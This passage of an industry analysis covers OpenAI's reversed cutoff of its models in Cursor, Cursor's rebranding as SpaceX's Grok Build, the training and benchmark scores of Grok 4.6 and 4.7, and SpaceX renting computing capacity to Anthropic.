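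Truell replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Engadget reported this as 5% of customers, which is a different measure. If every customer sent 5% of their requests to OpenAI's models, the cutoff would affect all of them. Truell also had a reason to make the loss sound small.

Developers could still have used OpenAI's models by entering their own OpenAI account key and paying OpenAI's standard prices, or by going through a cloud service such as Microsoft Azure. Using their own key would not have fully resolved OpenAI's concern, because Cursor's June data policy let Cursor train on those requests too if Privacy Mode was off.

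That makes it more likely that competition also played a part in the decision. The market research firm IDC (2026) argued that the withdrawal strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, by removing a leading alternative harness for OpenAI's models. IDC expected companies to link their models more tightly to their own tools.

OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. It extended access on 12 November, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the deal strengthened protections around the use of its models and their output, and credited "important technical progress" by both teams. The companies may have found a way to keep OpenAI's output out of Grok's training data, but they have not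 described the protections.

They did not disclose the price either, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French news report, relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before its planned stock-market listing and that SpaceX may hope to rent computing capacity to OpenAI. Neither company has confirmed these guesses.

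Anthropic never announced a cutoff. After OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would "continue to increase compute to support Claude models in Cursor". Anthropic had treated Windsurf very differently, but Windsurf did not own chips that Anthropic needed. IDC describes Anthropic's relationship with SpaceX as an alliance shaped by computing power and access to customers.

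### From Cursor to Grok Build

SpaceX retired the Cursor name on 30 November. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) explains that the editor became Grok Build and kept many of its features. SpaceXAI's older terminal tool, which was already called Grok Build, kept its interface but now runs Cursor's software for coordinating agents.

This makes some earlier test results easy to misread. Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.5 in July using SpaceXAI's original Grok Build tool, and the model may do better or worse in the product that now has that name.

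SpaceX had already merged the two companies' product and machine-learning teams after the purchase, according to the Japanese site ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026). Truell is now senior vice president of AI software at SpaceXSI, SpaceX's newer name for SpaceXAI. In January, Truell had told Cursor's staff that they needed their own model to compete with their suppliers. By November, Truell was working for a company with its own flagship models and promising customers that it was "continuing to double down" on model choice.

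Some of the new features are meant to win customers from those same suppliers. ITmedia describes commands that copy a programmer's settings from Claude Code and resume unfinished sessions from Claude Code or Codex. These commands make it easier to try Grok Build in the middle of a project.

The future of Composer is less clear. When Grok 4.5 came out, Cursor promised more models of Composer 2.5's size, but both Composer 2 and 2.5 were built from a Chinese model. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, relaying a CNBC report, says Cursor told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out open models made in China, but set no date.

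The partnership also lets Cursor build a small model from SpaceXAI's technology. Grok 4.5 can't replace Composer because it costs far more per coding task. If Cursor dropped Composer without a small replacement, customers would lose the company's cheapest in-house model.

### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, five weeks after Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer round of continued pretraining that included AI-generated material. The model then went through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, and finally reinforcement learning. For the fine-tuning, SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 produce new examples in several harnesses and at several levels of effort, then used other models to filter out the bad ones.

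The first joint model helped train the second. The mix of harnesses may also have addressed one of Grok 4.5's weaknesses, which was that it seemed to do worse outside its maker's own software.

SpaceXAI published these scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The last column shows the scores Artificial Analysis gave the older models in June and July.

| Model | August | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
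| Fable 5 | 62 | 60 |
| Grok 4.6 | 61 | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 59 |
| Grok 4.5 | 56 | 54 |

All three older models gained two points, so the index had probably changed. The improvement from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 is therefore five points, not the seven implied by Grok 4.5's July score of 54.

Two days after that release, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, although it had almost caught up on this index. He may have been thinking of customers and revenue, where the gap was much wider, or of models that rivals had not yet released. Cursor was more upbeat in its statement on the purchase, calling Grok 4.6 "an early look at what we can now build together".

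Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. Cursor and SpaceXAI again trained the model together, using a new base model larger than Grok 4.6's. According to Cursor, the RL run was longer and concentrated on problems that take many hours. The standard context window is 256,000 tokens, with an option for 500,000. Grok 4.7 has the same price and speed as Grok 4.6, even though a larger model normally costs more to run.

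It is harder to tell how much better the model is. Cursor reported 48.6% on version 4.1 of CursorBench, but SpaceXAI had tested Grok 4.6 on version 3.2, and Cursor has since made the test much harder. BriefTea's *Grok 4.7 lands after two months of Musk teasing* gives a more direct comparison from the company's own testing, in which the score on electrical engineering tasks rose from 53% to 64%, presumably from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7. That is a large gain in one specialised subject and may not carry over to ordinary programming.

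Grok 4.7 was still the newest full release in early December. Schock (2026) writes in *Grok 4.8* that its successor had no confirmed date, price or benchmark scores on 6 December, although a teaser image had started a rumour about 9 December. Musk had described Grok 4.8 as a 2.5-trillion-parameter model, one trillion parameters larger than V9. In mid-November, he spoke of a limited release followed by one or two weeks of final work, but that period passed without a general launch.

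Musk did not expect Grok 4.8 to take the lead. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that when a user asked on 10 November how the model compared with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, Musk answered, "Not as good. Opus 5.5 is a masterpiece." He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 in two or three months, or by about February 2027. His forecast for V9 was three to four weeks too early, and Anthropic will probably have newer models by February.

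Part of the delay may come from a software rewrite. Musk said the company had replaced its programs for RL and for running models with new ones in C and C++, with help from engineers at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business. Such a rewrite can make later models cheaper to train and run, but it does not by itself improve a model's answers.

### SpaceX rents chips to its competitors

While SpaceXAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic and Google, SpaceX was renting them computing capacity. Anthropic's full rate of $1.25 billion a month comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the $7.6 billion that SpaceX's AI business took in during the third quarter.

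The AI business made a profit that quarter, after heavy losses in 2025. *أكثر من 100 شركة تنضم إلى برنامج سبيس إكس للذكاء الفائق*, from the news site Lebanon24, attributes the profit to the computing deals for SpaceX's data centres in Memphis. The profit is poor evidence that Grok covers its own costs, because rental income from those deals could offset a loss on the models.

Renting out chips makes sense for SpaceX as long as it has more than Grok's customers and engineers can use. The choice becomes harder as SpaceXAI's own needs grow. Using 50,000 chips for three months of training would mean giving up about $580 million in rent at Anthropic's rate.

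Those needs are growing quickly. If Grok 4.8 uses the same share of its parameters for each token as V9 did, it needs about two-thirds more computation per token. Longer rollouts increase the total further, and more customers would too. If SpaceX runs short of capacity, it will have to build more, wait longer for its own models, or rent less to the companies it is trying to overtake.

Taking capacity back from Anthropic would also be risky for Grok Build, because Anthropic could respond by restricting Claude there, and many customers might switch to another editor to keep using it. Anthropic also has reason to be cautious, because it would struggle to replace SpaceX's chips quickly. This mutual dependence probably protects the choice of models in Grok Build better than either company's promises do. This protection would weaken if Anthropic found enough chips elsewhere, or if Grok became good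 enough that customers no longer asked for Claude.

### How many people use the joint models?

The public figures are of little use for measuring what the joint model changed. Grok's share of the traffic in Cursor would be the most useful figure, but Truell's 5% covers only OpenAI. The other 95% includes Claude, Gemini, Composer and Grok, in unknown proportions.

Truell's figure shows that test scores are a poor guide to which models Cursor's customers use. GPT-5.5 matched Grok 4.5 on Artificial Analysis's coding index in July, yet OpenAI's models together handled only a twentieth of Cursor's traffic. Programmers who prefer OpenAI's models may work in Codex instead. Grok 4.5's good test scores therefore don't prove that many people chose it.

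SpaceX said the number of paid weekly users of Grok Bot, its AI agent for office work, doubled to more than 800,000 in October, according to Lebanon24. More than 130 companies had also gained early access to a partner programme for deploying Grok in businesses. Both figures suggest growing demand for Grok, but Grok Bot is separate from the coding tools, and companies with early access may not use Grok regularly.

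Revenue figures don't clearly show the joint model's effect either, because SpaceX's AI business earns most of its money from rent and Cursor's sales include subscriptions from people who mainly use Claude. xAI's models had already lost most of their developer traffic on OpenRouter before the partnership. Grok 4.5 gave those developers a better reason to return, but none of these figures shows how many did.

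### The July models in December

By December, all three models in the July comparison had newer replacements.

| Model in July | Newer models from the same company |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 and 4.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 and 5.5, Fable 5.1 and 5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 |

TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that even GPT-5.6, the successor to GPT-5.5, will leave ChatGPT on 23 December, less than six months after its general release. Developers can still use GPT-5.5 in their own software, and OpenAI had set no shutdown date for it, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

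The gap between Grok 4.5 and the new leaders is hard to quantify. Grok 4.5 scored 83.3% in July on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so that score can't be compared with the 66.4% Anthropic reported for Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Musk's own ranking is more informative. When Grok 4.5 was already two releases old, he said that the next release, Grok 4.8, would still fall short of Opus 5.5. Anthropic had introduced Fable 5.2, a stronger model than Opus 5.5, the day before.
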